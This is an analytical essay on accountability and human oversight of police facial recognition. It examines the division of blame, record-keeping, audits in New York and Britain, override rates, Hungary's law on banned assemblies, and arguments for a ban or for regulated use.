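These cases are a biased sample, because a halt is most likely to become known if a journalist, court or regulator takes an interest. The table cannot show how often harmful systems continue unnoticed, and the average of its delays would be a poor estimate of the delay in a typical case. Some organisations also stop using a system without announcing it. After police in Tampa, Florida, deployed live facial recognition in 2001, the ACLU obtained logs showing many errors and no one identified from the police database. The police admitted only then that they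 had not used the software for months.

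## Who answers when oversight fails, and what records does that need?

The failure in Tampa became known because the police kept logs that the ACLU could read. Without such records, investigators of a wrongful stop have to rely on people's memories, and each person involved can truthfully say that someone else made a decision that mattered.

### Dividing up the responsibility

Under Sterz and colleagues' test, people are responsible for an outcome if they had the knowledge, power and self-control to prevent it. By this test, everyone involved in a facial recognition system is responsible for some failures, but it would be unfair to blame them for others.

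| Party | Should answer for | Would be unfairly blamed for |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who authorises | Purpose, place, duration and staffing | A fault that the supplier concealed |
| Person who builds the watchlist | Each entry, its photograph and its removal | A cancelled warrant that nobody reported |
| Operator | Her comparison of the two pictures | A lookalike that nobody could have spotted in the time |
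| Officer who acts | The questions, the corroboration and any use of force | An error in a warrant that another force obtained |
| Supplier | Claims about accuracy, known weaknesses, effects of updates | An arrest without corroboration |
| Regulator | Inspections, and checks that promised changes happen | Breaches it had no staff to find |
| Court | The order it makes on the facts it has | Facts that the police left out |

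In Kimberlee Williams's case, the detectives bore more responsibility than the arresting officers or the court commissioner, because any of the detectives could have asked where she was when the cheques were cashed.

Whoever sets the threshold should also be accountable. The police chiefs' council set it for the Police National Database, and no detective could overrule it. If a detective arrests someone on a false match that the stricter threshold would have removed, the detective should answer for the arrest and the council for the threshold.

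### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common way of misplacing blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if that person had little control over it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had suggested that an open valve was closed.

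The Rotorua supermarket case is milder. The company blamed human error after staff confronted Te Ani Solomon. Staff did fail to correct the match, but that does not explain why the system made it, and the company had chosen the threshold and designed the checks that failed.

The Police National Database poses a similar risk. Officials responded to the algorithm's known bias partly by promising more staff training. Training may help, but it also makes it easier to blame an investigator for missing an error the algorithm was known to make.

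Sometimes the person closest to the error does deserve the blame. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident, after a facial recognition search. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall and has said the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. If the police had that description, a detective could have noticed the eight-inch difference without knowing anything about algorithms. Prosecutors share the responsibility if, as his lawyer says, they continued the case after the defence offered evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

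An investigator needs records made at the time to tell whether an officer was careless or is being made a scapegoat. The records have to show what the officer could see, how long they had to decide and whether anyone would have obeyed a refusal.

### Reconstructing one identification

Suppose that an investigator wants to examine a single stop or arrest six months later. She would need a record of:

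- the purpose of the search or deployment, and who authorised it under which rule
- the source and date of each picture, with the original and any edited version
- the software version, the database or watchlist, and the threshold
- the match and its similarity score, plus the rest of the candidate list in a retrospective search
- the reviewer's name, what she could see, her decision and her reason
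- any override, meaning a decision to reject or reverse the match, and whether the officers complied
- the intervention, including any corroboration the officers already had
- the outcome, such as a release, a charge, a dismissed case or a confirmed misidentification

Every entry also needs a time. If an officer stopped the person at 14:03:10 and the operator dismissed the alert at 14:03:20, the dismissal came too late to prevent the stop. If the stop came a minute after the dismissal, the officer may have ignored it.

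Los Angeles shows how hard it is to count false identifications when police don't record what happens after a search. Its police ran nearly 2,000 searches in 2021, and about 55% of them, or roughly 1,100, produced a match. For each search, officers had to complete a form with the investigator's name, the reason, the result and the date. But the form had no place for what happened next, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD doesn't fully track its use of facial recognition, report finds* (2022). When the president of the police commission asked for the demographics of people falsely identified, the department's inspector general, Mark Smith, replied that he knew of no way to count them.

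The EU's AI Act will require a partial record. Under Article 12, remote biometric identification systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 26 will also require deployers to document each retrospective use in the police file. Article 12's minimum list omits the threshold, the reviewer's reason, and the outcome, so an investigator could learn who confirmed a false match but might not learn why.

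Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement for police logs to record a justification each time someone consults or discloses personal data. This saves officers from typing a reason that is often a formality, but the reason for a facial recognition search is one of the few things an investigator cannot work out later from the computer's own data.

### New York's missing reviews

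The most detailed recent test of such records was in New York. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, complained that police were evading their own limits on facial recognition. The city's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD investigated and published its report on 17 November 2026. It found that the police had largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but had broken some of their own policies and failed to meet some legal requirements.

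Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that the police department's Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. It also reports that about 33% of the searches recorded by another unit, the Intelligence Division, in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. These are different sets of searches, so the 33% figure does not apply to the 26,000 analyses.

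Even the 33% figure needs some caution. The inspector general found the department's written requirements ambiguous, and some of those searches may have produced no candidate for a supervisor to approve. Police policy also requires a colleague to review each candidate, but units had failed to document these reviews. A blank entry could mean that nobody checked the candidate or that somebody did but didn't record it. The department says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and its requests into one case management system.

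Investigators also found that the software included a paintbrush tool and let staff export pictures for editing elsewhere. Officials acknowledged that some former staff had edited images extensively. An analyst who paints in a hidden eye is searching partly for a feature she invented. A city law passed in 2025 now requires the police to keep both the original and the edited version of a picture, record the changes and carry out annual audits. The department had rejected similar recommendations in 2022.

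Some searches took place outside the department. Its rules, as quoted by the Legal Aid Society, allowed a search beyond its own photographs only if one of three named senior officials approved it in a specific case for "an articulable reason". The logs listed 98 approved requests between October 2023 and October 2025, all sent to US Customs and Border Protection. The inspector general found that the approvals had not followed the policy then in force and that the records contained little explanation of them.

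In another case, a police investigator got a fire department official to use Clearview AI to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator. A judge found that this "clearly contravene[d] official NYPD policy". Even a complete log of the police department's own searches would not have included this one, so the inspector general wants formal authorisation and auditable records for searches through outside agencies too.

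The department also had no routine process for reviewing new federal tests of its algorithms, although a supplier's update can change both accuracy and bias. Its understanding of the software seems uncertain in other ways. The NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), notes that an earlier draft said the software does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department removed the statement after public comments, citing a lack of standard definitions.

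The inspector general made 17 recommendations, but her office may struggle to check whether the police carry them out because it has so few staff. It had 10 in May 2026, compared with as many as 37 in 2017, and five open cases instead of the usual two dozen or so, according to Streetsblog's *Mayor Mamdani Has Not Staffed Up NYPD Oversight Office* (2026). Its previous head had resigned in December. The facial recognition report took about fifteen months from the complaint.

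### What override rates can and cannot show

The New York logs of outside searches contained 98 approvals and no refusals. If each request had independently had even a 3% chance of refusal, 98 approvals in a row would occur only about one time in twenty. Approval was therefore probably close to automatic, unless staff dropped weak requests informally or nobody recorded the refusals.

For facial recognition matches, the override rate is the share that reviewers reject. If *p* is the share of matches that are false, and *H* and *F* are again the shares of false and correct matches that a reviewer rejects, then:

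override rate = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

A supervisor who knows only the override rate cannot work out *H*, which is the figure that matters to a misidentified person. Suppose that three operators each handled the 292 alerts of the Western Australian trial and dismissed nine:

| Operator | False alerts dismissed, of 9 | Correct alerts dismissed, of 283 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 3.1% |
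| B | 4 | 5 | 3.1% |
| C | 0 | 9 | 3.1% |

Operators A and C have identical override rates, even though A made no mistakes and C stopped only correct matches. A rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from excellent software or from an operator who confirms every match.

The override rate is useful mainly for comparisons. If two operators work similar deployments and one dismisses 1% of alerts while the other dismisses 8%, a supervisor has good reason to review their decisions. A sudden fall in the rate after a new target for stops would also be worth investigating. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake because an operator could meet it by rejecting correct matches.

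Knowing the outcomes would help tell the three operators apart, but a dismissed alert rarely has one because nobody stops the person. A trained examiner could later compare the pictures again without seeing the operator's answer. But the police would then have to keep images of probably innocent people for longer, which conflicts with the rapid deletion that New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner counted in the supermarkets' favour. Keeping a small sample for a few days, where investigators can't access it, would be a reasonable compromise.

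### The British audits

The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, summarises five audits of six police forces in England and Wales. The regulator audited South Wales and Gwent jointly, and Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester separately. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

The forces generally had a documented legal basis and did not use more data than they needed in live deployments. They generally complied better in live than in retrospective use. The regulator listed four areas for urgent attention: senior oversight and staff training, records of what data a force holds and shares, the sources and retention of pictures for retrospective searches, and checks on accuracy and bias.

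The audit of the Met followed in November and showed the same pattern. It produced 11 recommendations on live use and 18 on retrospective use. Biometric Update reported that all three recommendations the ICO marked as urgent concerned retrospective searches, as did another 11 high-priority ones. The number of recommendations is a poor way to rank forces, partly because the audits differed in scope. In Leicestershire, for example, the ICO looked only at retrospective searches.

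At the Met, the data protection officer, whose job is to monitor compliance, appeared "detached" from the oversight of retrospective searches. The force's information register did not list the Police National Database separately. Staff told the auditors that they search that database only if the Met's own system finds no match, but the force had not documented this process properly. An investigator would want to know if the first search failed, because police may then have found their suspect only by searching a larger set of faces, where a lookalike is more likely.

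The regulator nevertheless gave the Metropolitan Police's retrospective use the same "reasonable" rating as its live use, because the force had procedures to support compliance with data protection law. That rating does not show whether the force's reviewers can recognise a false match. The force also had to write an impact assessment for retrospective searches, because the Data Protection Act 2018 requires one when handling personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment sets out how searches should be done, so an investigator still needs the log of the search itself.

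Internal checks do not fill the gap. LBC reported that seven forces had not appointed an auditor for their searches. Big Brother Watch concludes from the inspectorate's report that people could become suspects without any documented reason, and this follows directly from the missing records.

The forces took part in the ICO's five audits voluntarily, and the audits' recommendations are not binding. The regulator also has stronger powers, and in August 2026 it announced, separately from these audits, that it had issued the Met with an enforcement notice and a reprimand over data protection failures. It says it may also take further action over the Police National Database and is monitoring any harm from incorrect matches. That monitoring depends largely on forces that may not know when a match was wrong.

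### Does the affected person ever find out?

Someone stopped near a facial recognition van can usually guess why, because police put up signs. After a retrospective search, the person may never find out that police used facial recognition, or may find out too late to sue, as Kimberlee Williams did.

In Britain, people can ask a police force what data it holds about them, but the force may withhold information that could harm an investigation. This exception is reasonable while a suspect might destroy evidence, but much less so once the police have cleared him. People are also unlikely to ask if they don't know that a search took place.

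American defendants depend mainly on what prosecutors disclose. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, who was accused of robbery, was entitled to details of the facial recognition search New York police had run that led to him, including the software's error rates. The ruling helps a defendant whose lawyer knows about the search, but if police left entries in the search log blank, prosecutors would have little to hand over.

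A person who does find out can complain to the police force or, in Britain, to the ICO. The ICO can order a force to change its practices but cannot award compensation, so a person who wants compensation has to negotiate with the force or sue. A misidentified person who loses twenty minutes will rarely find a lawsuit worth the cost. A simpler remedy would be for officers to give the person a slip of paper after every false match, with the reason for the stop, the log entry number and instructions for complaining. After a retrospective search, police could send the same information once doing so no longer threatened the investigation.

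Lawsuits have achieved the most in Detroit, where three people sued after wrongful arrests. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours. Robert Williams's settlement included $300,000 and the new limits on arrests. Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

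The settlement probably contributed to this fall, although searches had already dropped from 136 in 2021. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the count does not show whether each search became safer. All nine requests in 2025 concerned Black males, and only one produced a lead. The public can at least debate whether that is too few, because Detroit's civilian police board reports the number of searches, the crimes involved and the race of the people searched for.

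### The civil liberties network's minimum standards

The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations, which has 15 national members including the ACLU, doubts that better accountability can make police use of facial recognition acceptable. In *Eyes on the Watchers*, Cronin, Saavedra Rionda and colleagues set out the network's principles for police use, but they also argue that no legislation can currently guard against the risks and that police should be banned from using the technology. They present the principles as existing minimum standards for accountability and for limiting harm, and want each country to go further.

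The network treats software, equipment, data, procedures and people as parts of a single facial recognition system. This makes it harder to blame an operator alone, because the organisation has to answer for how the parts work together. New York's published policy falls short of this approach because it names the department's suppliers but not the products it uses. Cronin and colleagues also warn that outdated lists of fugitives can lead to wrongful arrests, so the people who maintain a watchlist matter as much as those who review its matches.

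The ICO, by contrast, says it is committed to enabling responsible use. When audits find missing records and untrained staff, the ICO treats these as faults that a force can fix with an action plan. The network could reply that police have had years to fix them. New York's police department rejected recommendations on image records in 2022 and kept using the technology, and Los Angeles police had used it more than 30,000 times since 2009 despite claims to the contrary.

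That history is a stronger argument against relying on voluntary promises than for a complete ban. No force described here has yet kept full records and submitted them to an independent body that could order it to stop, so the safeguards that the network considers inadequate remain largely untried. Until a force does so, it would be fair to put the burden of proof on the police, for instance by suspending software access for any unit that cannot produce a complete record of its searches.

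## Which harms can oversight not prevent?

An operator can protect a passer-by from a false match, but not from being scanned, because the scan is over before an alert reaches her. Most of the people scanned would never come to a reviewer's attention, even if the police force kept complete records and trained its reviewers well. In the Met's 2026 deployments, only about one face in 1,600 produced an alert.

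### People who never trigger an alert

People disagree about whether the scan itself does any harm. *Policing FRT*, by the civil liberties network INCLO, describes processing someone's face as a serious interference with their rights, whether or not it produces a match. INCLO adds that perfect accuracy would multiply the risks, presumably because an error-free system would be better at tracking people.

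In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal thought the effect on Ed Bridges was negligible and declined to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. This reasoning suits one afternoon's deployment better than the fixed cameras planned for London's West End, which could scan the same shop worker twice a day for years. The cumulative effect on that worker might not be negligible, even if the police deleted each template immediately.

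Every live deployment of facial recognition captures people the police are not looking for, and only someone who acts before the cameras start can prevent that harm. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, says deployments that capture such people need special scrutiny for proportionality.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament voted 136 to 27 to ban Pride events, one day after receiving the bill. The Associated Press's *Hungary’s parliament passes a law banning Pride events* (2025) reported that the law made it an offence to hold or attend an assembly that violated the country's "child protection" rules, which prohibited depicting or promoting homosexuality to minors. Attendees risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about $546), and the police could use facial recognition to identify them.

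Hungary authorised facial recognition in 2016 for use against terrorists and international criminals, according to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026). The system draws on photographs from identity cards, driving licences and passports, so it covers most Hungarians. Before 2025, police could use it for infractions, the least serious class of offence, only if the penalty included custody. The new rules, as EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* explains, extended its use to all infractions, which in principle include jaywalking.

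Suppose a reviewer in Budapest compares a photograph of a marcher with a candidate from this database, and the software has found the right person. She has no error to correct, and a second reviewer would agree with her. Phone records placing the marcher at the parade would corroborate the match and make the fine harder to overturn. The state would punish someone for attending a peaceful march even though every safeguard against false matches had worked.

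The reviewer could refuse for reasons of conscience. Sterz and colleagues would require a reviewer to be willing to do so, because their conditions for effective oversight include fitting intentions. But a government that wants to fine marchers also controls the police who choose and supervise the reviewers, and it is unlikely to pick people who will refuse.

Hungary seems to have used the law mainly as a threat. More than 100,000 people defied the ban in June 2025, according to Washington Blade's *Hungarian authorities lift Budapest Pride ban* (2026), and Qubit reports that police brought no proceedings against participants. The authorities did act against two organisers, whom they did not need facial recognition to find. Prosecutors opened a case against Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, who had made the march a municipal event, and the organiser of a march in the city of Pécs received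 a fine, according to Infobae's *Un año después de la prohibición de Orbán* (2026).

It is unclear whether police searched for any marchers' faces and then took no action. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly* warns that the authorities may retain the biometric data of peaceful demonstrators, so even a search that leads to no fine could matter.

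EU law offered uncertain protection. A European Commission spokesperson said that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police searched in real time or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Article 5 of the Act does not permit live searches for people who merely attend a banned march. Karolina Iwanska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told a forum in Budapest that her organisation and its partners had analysed the Hungarian system and concluded that police could use it in real time, which would put Hungary's law in breach of the Act. The Act's limits on retrospective searches do not apply until December 2027.

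Voters and judges did more than any overseer to end the ban. Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026, and days later the EU's Court of Justice struck down the 2021 law behind the "child protection" rules. *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* (The Journal, 2026) reported that police allowed the 2026 march and that parliament removed the ban on LGBTQ content on 13 October.

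The facial recognition power lasted longer, and the new government had not changed it by September 2026, almost eighteen months after the vote. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) called the government's bill an important step but an unfinished job. Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reported the group's warning that other provisions used to prohibit Pride would remain. Accounts of the October vote describe changes to the content rules but do not mention facial recognition.

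Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union wants parliament to repeal the power as quickly as it passed it. He points out that the new government is popular, and that people too easily judge a surveillance power by how they expect the current government to use it. His concern is reasonable, since a later government could inherit the database and the legal authority to search it, then use them to identify people who commit any new infraction it creates.

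### Do people stay away?

Someone who skips a march for fear of the cameras leaves no scan, alert or log entry for a reviewer to examine, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. Researchers have little direct evidence of such people so far, and would have to look for them outside the police records.

INCLO cites a 2024 qualitative study of the effects of surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The study can help explain why people change their behaviour, but it cannot show what share of people do so in London or Budapest. At the Budapest forum, Pete Fussey, who had observed the Met's early trials, described research in which regular encounters with police drones affected children's trust in their communities. Drones are more conspicuous than cameras on lampposts, so facial recognition could have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if people learn that the cameras can identify them.

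The 2025 Budapest march drew the largest Pride crowd in the city's history despite the threat of identification, which is evidence against a simple theory of deterrence. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, now seems to have overstated the deterrent effect in arguing that none of the great political protests of recent decades would have taken place under such surveillance.

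Even with this turnout, some people may have stayed at home. The ban turned Pride into a protest against the government, which probably drew people who would not otherwise have marched. A crowd of 100,000 also protects its members, because the police could hardly process that many fines. A few hundred people in a smaller city would have less protection, and a teacher who feared for her job might have avoided either march. Szabó believes that people had already understood from the cameras that taking part could lead to identification later.

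A police force could reassure people by promising not to use facial recognition at protests, but only if people believed the promise. A law requiring a court's permission for such use would be more credible than a policy the force could change the following month.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none of the seven gives a precise definition of it. Green makes three claims about such policies:

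1. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies expect of them.
2. The policies therefore give false assurance, which helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms.
3. When an algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the people who operate it instead of the leaders and suppliers who chose and built it.

Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from American courts, where algorithms estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These findings may not apply to facial recognition, where overriding a match means leaving someone alone rather than jailing them. An officer can also check a match by asking for a passport, while a judge cannot check a prediction at the hearing.

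Green also cites the Met's early trials, in which police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The trial figures roughly support this, since operators accepted 62% of the alerts and officers confirmed only 19% as correct. The operators were overconfident, but they did not approve every alert, as they rejected the other 38%. In the laboratory, even untrained volunteers caught most of the hardest false matches.

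A more general reason for doubt is that agencies usually adopt software because it outperforms people, then ask those same people to check it. For facial recognition, this objection applies mainly to comparing two pictures. An officer who knows that a suspect was at work 400 miles away has information the software lacks, so she can correct the software without being better at recognising faces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Green acknowledges this as contrary evidence. The first claim is therefore too sweeping, but Green is right that an agency should not assume its reviewers will succeed.

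For the second claim, Green uses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence. A facial recognition lead can avoid this contradiction because it can change whom a detective investigates without counting as evidence against that person.

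The Police National Database is better evidence for the second claim, because the Home Office defended a search it knew to be biased by pointing to the people who check its results. Detroit relied even more heavily on staff to reject wrong results. Its police chief admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

False assurance is not inevitable, though. In *Bridges*, the judges refused to accept a human check as a substitute for investigating bias. It is also hard to prove that an agency would have given up an algorithm without a reviewer to cite. Green shows how officials defend these systems, but this is weaker evidence of what they would have done without a reviewer.

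The third claim fits what happened after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The three companies behind the system blamed how the police had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had introduced a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in a mostly Black city. The detective's work was still careless, and disciplining him need not excuse the people above him. The 2024 settlement made the city pay and change its rules, but that took a lawsuit and more than four years.

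Green goes further and argues that even ideal overseers could not prevent harm from an algorithm that violates human rights or expands surveillance. Hungary's law supports this claim. Green adds that better oversight would make such a system harder to oppose. That may be politically true, but it is a poor reason to accept worse oversight, which would harm the people whom the software wrongly identifies.

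### Justification before use

Green would require agencies to show that oversight works instead of assuming it. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all and whether people can oversee it. The first question depends on people's fundamental rights, the algorithm's reliability and how much individual judgement the decision needs. To answer the second, the agency would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and would keep monitoring the staff after adoption.

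The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar requirement since 2018: city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

For facial recognition, the answer to the first question depends on the use. Reliable software may be well suited to comparing two faces, which takes little discretion. Deciding whether to stop a person on the street takes much more, so by the same reasoning a human should make that decision. An agency would therefore have to justify each use separately instead of seeking approval for facial recognition as a whole.

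Green would not let police reach that point, because he thinks only a ban can remedy the harms in Detroit. His procedure does not depend on that conclusion, so someone who disagrees could still adopt it.

Public approval is the weakest part of the proposal. Hungary's elected parliament approved facial recognition for banned assemblies by five to one. Liberties' *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* notes that there was no public debate, so the approval would fail Green's test. But a majority that large might well have voted the same way after months of hearings. An unpopular minority also needs a court that can overrule the majority, preferably quickly. The European Commission challenged Hungary's 2021 law in 2022 but did not win until 2026.

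### A ban on use in public spaces

While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Human Rights Watch joined 180 rights groups and experts in calling for an end to facial recognition surveillance in public spaces and in migration and asylum. It sees "no safe use-case for this technology on our streets or at our borders". It argues mainly that scanning people en masse amounts to mass surveillance, which it considers incompatible with human rights law. It adds that governments use the technology against protesters and ethnic minorities, and that companies have not regulated themselves effectively.

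The argument about misuse is partly a prediction. Chatham House observes that in cities with video monitoring, adding facial recognition often takes only a software update. A government that installs cameras to find murder suspects could therefore extend the search to protesters by changing a watchlist. A ban would make this harder but would not fully prevent it, because a parliament able to pass laws in a day could repeal the ban just as quickly.

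Better review of alerts would not answer the objection to mass scanning, because people review alerts only after faces have been scanned. Supporters of a ban who care most about misuse might reconsider if an independent authority had repeatedly refused requests from its own government and the police had obeyed. Those who object to the scan itself would probably still want a ban.

### Use within strict limits

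Others think the technology can be lawful in some circumstances. Chatham House says compliance with human rights law depends on how police use it, including whether they search in real time, whom they scan and how long they keep the images. The EU's Article 5 similarly limits use to a short list of purposes and requires outside authorisation.

Participants in the Budapest forum mostly wanted an independent body to help with supervision, a ban on trading the data, and notification of anyone the authorities had identified. A civil liberties group organised the event, so these views may not be typical of Hungarians. But the demand for notification is sensible, because a person who knows about a search can challenge its purpose even if the match was correct.

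This position depends on the limits being enforced even under pressure. To persuade people who hold it to allow wider use, an oversight body would have to show that it rejects weak requests and that police search only for permitted purposes. If the body approved every request, or if a government could avoid its review by calling a search retrospective, those people would have good reason to support a ban instead.

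### Regulated use

Police bodies and the Home Office want wider use of facial recognition under clearer rules, mainly because they believe it finds people officers would otherwise miss. They cite the Met's 962 arrests in a year and the time retrospective searches save. These benefits are real, but an arrest count does not show how many of those arrested would have been found anyway, or how many were later convicted.

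Gikay (2026) argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that a ban or moratorium would deprive police of an effective tool and prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to regulate it. He notes that campaigners also opposed security cameras, which many people now consider indispensable for solving crimes. Both points have some force, but a moratorium could still allow tests with actors or recorded footage, like those of the Essex system, and researchers can learn a good deal from them. The history of security cameras also partly supports the critics, because camera footage now supplies pictures for facial recognition searches that few people would have anticipated when the cameras were installed.

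The law Gikay proposes is stricter than his criticism of campaigners might suggest. It would ban deployments for certain categories of offence, require independent authorisation for deployments that need closer scrutiny, and create a single place for people to complain and seek redress. Police could still authorise routine deployments themselves.

The public seems to want both the technology and limits on it. In a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, about 70% of British adults supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, and 55% wanted the government to restrict police use, so at least a quarter must have held both views. The survey predates most of the deployments described here, and people who support using facial recognition to catch suspects may not support using it to scan a protest.

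Supporters of regulated use should change their minds if oversight failed a fair test. One such test would plant false matches in real shifts. Another would compare similar districts with and without cameras, to see whether ordinary police work finds nearly as many wanted people. Gikay asks for rules based on demonstrable evidence, so he would presumably accept such results. Police chiefs may not, since they knowingly went back to a biased setting on the national database in 2024.
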